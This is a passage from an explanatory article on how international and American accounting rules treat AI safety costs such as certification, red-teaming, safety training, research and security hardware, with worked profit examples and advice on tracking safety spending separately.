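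Companies can also capitalise some costs of fulfilling a contract if no other rule covers them. These costs must relate directly to a specific contract, create or improve resources that the company will use to deliver what it promised, and be recoverable. Setting up a separate, more secure environment for one bank might qualify. An audit done only to reassure the bank probably wouldn't, because it doesn't improve anything the vendor uses to serve the bank.

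### Six costs under both sets of rules

| Cost | International rules | American rules | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First certification fee** | Usually expense; possibly an asset if the law requires the certificate to sell a particular product | Usually expense | Does the certificate give the company a right that it controls? |
| **Annual re-audit** | Expense | Expense | In which year did the auditor do the work? |
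| **Pre-release red-teaming** | Asset if the model already meets the six development conditions; otherwise expense | Expense while important features are unproven; possibly an asset after that | When did the uncertainty end? |
| **Safety training of a model to be sold** | Same as red-teaming | Depends on how customers receive the model and whether its features are proven | When did the uncertainty end, and how much of a shared training run was for safety? |
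| **General safety research** | Expense | Expense | Where does research end? |
| **Security hardware** | Asset | Asset, unless it serves one research project and has no other future use | How long will it be useful? |

A vendor could argue for capitalising the cost of a certificate because the certificate gives it an identifiable right to display a mark. American companies can sometimes capitalise the cost of registering an internet domain, which gives them a similar right to use a name. The vendor's argument is weaker if the certifier can withdraw the mark, or if the vendor can't show that customers care about it. American rules also require companies to expense the start-up costs of selling to an entirely new class of customers.

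A vendor that pays in December for a re-audit in February has an asset at the end of the year, because the auditor still owes it the work. Under IAS 38, the vendor expenses the full amount in February because it has then received the auditor's services. It can't spread the cost over the twelve months until the next audit, even though it will keep showing customers the report.

If a vendor did capitalise its first certificate, it would normally spread the cost over the certificate's term. It could use a longer period only if it had evidence that it could renew the certificate without significant cost. Otherwise, the IASB treats renewal as buying a new asset.

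A red team can do both research and development. Attacking a nearly finished agent to check that its safeguards work is a form of product testing, which companies can capitalise under either set of rules if they meet the other conditions. Investigating whether a new kind of model could help criminals at all is closer to research. Under the American rules, companies can't begin capitalising until tests have resolved the uncertainty about a new feature, so the most informative red-teaming is often an expense.

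American accounting rules are stricter about capitalising costs once internal-use software is in service. A company expenses maintenance and can capitalise an upgrade only if it lets the software perform new tasks. Training a released model to refuse dangerous requests removes abilities from its users, so it looks more like maintenance. Giving a bank's AI agent a new tool for detecting stolen accounts could count as an upgrade. Two safety improvements that cost the same and prevent equal losses could therefore affect this year's profit differently.

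Accounting for general safety research leaves the least room for judgement. If a discovery later proves profitable, the company doesn't change how it recorded the research cost. Security hardware is also fairly simple to account for. If a developer pays $900,000 for equipment that it expects to use for three years, it records a $300,000 expense each year. It expenses guards' wages and routine servicing costs as it incurs them.

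### The case for capitalising more

Expensing safety work can make a company look less profitable than a rival that skips it. Suppose two vendors each earn $5 million a year before safety costs, and one spends $2 million on safety training that will protect its product for two years. If it expenses the full amount in the first year, it reports a profit of $3 million that year, while its rival reports $5 million. If it spreads the cost over both years, it reports $4 million in each, which better reflects how long the training protects the product.

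The current rules also treat similar spending differently. A developer can capitalise a $1 million device that prevents thieves from copying its model, but it has to expense $1 million of research into a better way to prevent the same theft. When a company buys a startup, IAS 38 requires the buyer to record the startup's unfinished research as an asset if the project can be identified separately, even though the startup had to expense that research.

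### The case against

A company that capitalises a cost is telling investors that the spending will probably bring in money. Few vendors have good evidence that a certificate increases sales, and general safety research is even less certain to earn a return. Much of its benefit may go to outsiders and competitors, and only benefits that the company can keep for itself count towards making the research an asset.

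AI models also become outdated quickly. Suppose a developer capitalises $1.2 million of safety training and plans to spread the cost over 24 months, but replaces the model after eight. By then it has charged only $0.4 million against profit, and it has to write off the other $0.8 million at once. American rules require this when a company replaces internal-use software. The write-off reduces profit later than if the developer had expensed the full cost from the start.

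More capitalising would also give managers more opportunity to manipulate profits. If a project costs $1 million a month and a manager says the uncertainty ended three months before it did, the company leaves $3 million out of that period's expenses. The company's financial auditors can challenge the date, but they may know much less than its engineers about whether a safety method works. Some commenters on ASU 2025-06 worried that companies would need technical experts to make such judgements. The FASB didn't expect this, because companies already make similar ones.

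Investors generally told the FASB that they didn't want companies to capitalise much more of their software costs. Differences in how companies treat these costs make profits hard to compare, and some investors see developing software for sale as a normal running cost. That view also seems sensible for safety work that a developer has to repeat for every model. If the developer spends $2 million every year on work that lasts three years, it will eventually charge $2 million a year against profit, whether it expenses the work immediately or spreads the cost over three years.

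Expensing and capitalising give different results when spending grows. If a developer spends $1 million, then $2 million, then $4 million in successive years, expensing records a cost of $4 million in the third year. Capitalising spreads each amount over three years, starting in the year it was spent, so it records only $2.3 million. Capitalising would therefore improve reported results most for the developers whose spending grows fastest, though they would still use up cash just as quickly.

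The international rules may change. According to IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026), 12 of the board's 13 members voted on 19 November 2026 to begin a targeted review of when companies can record intangible assets, and to work on better disclosure. The board has not decided whether to change the tests for recording these assets. For safety spending, better disclosure looks more useful than recording more of the spending as an asset, because it would show investors how much a company spends without anyone having to guess how long the benefits will last.

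### Tracking the spending separately

A company doesn't have to wait for new rules to do this. It can label each invoice and timesheet as safety work, verification or neither, however it treats the cost in its accounts. Suppose a vendor buys a first certificate for a new product, a re-audit for an older one and the other four items, all near the end of the year:

| $ million | Amount spent | Expensed on a cautious reading of the rules | Expensed on a generous reading |
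|---|---|---|---|
| First certification fee | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Annual re-audit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pre-release red-teaming | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Safety training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| General safety research | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Security hardware | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4.0** | **3.0** | **1.1** |

The vendor's reported profit could differ by $1.9 million depending on how it interprets the accounting rules, but its separate record would show $3.5 million spent on safety work and $0.5 million on verification either way.

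Costs that safety shares with other work are the hardest to label. Suppose a training run costs $10 million and 5% of its examples concern safety. Dividing the cost in proportion assigns $0.5 million to safety. But if the run would have cost $9.8 million without those examples, they added only $0.2 million. A manager deciding whether to include them should use this incremental cost. A company reporting to investors could use either method, as long as it explains the method and uses it consistently.

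Investors would also need to know what the company counts as safety work. A developer could double its figure by including ordinary bug fixes. A company that wastes money on poor safety work would also seem more committed than one that does the same work for less. An outside auditor could check the definition and the total, but neither measures how safe the product is.

Neither international nor American accounting rules require companies to report safety spending separately. Companies report their total research and development expense, which can combine safety research with other work. American rules do require public companies to disclose a business segment's significant expenses if the segment's profit figure includes them and the company's top decision-maker regularly sees them. A developer whose chief executive reviews a large safety budget every quarter might therefore have to disclose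 it.

Verification costs are sometimes easier to find. Alphabet, for example, has reported what it paid for SOC audits. Companies listed in the United States also publish what they pay their financial auditor, with audit-related services in a separate category. That category may include SOC work, but it also includes other services and leaves out fees paid to anyone else, such as a laboratory that tests AI models.

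Analysts can ask a company for the rest: its total spending on safety work and on verification, how much of each it capitalised, and how much of its revenue came from customers that required a certificate. They can then adjust profits so that companies are comparable. If the vendor in the table reports a profit of $5 million on the generous reading, subtracting the extra $1.9 million it capitalised gives $3.1 million, which can be compared with the profit of a rival whose accounting is more cautious. In each later year, the analyst would also add back the part of that $1.9 million that the vendor charges against that year's profit, to avoid counting it twice.
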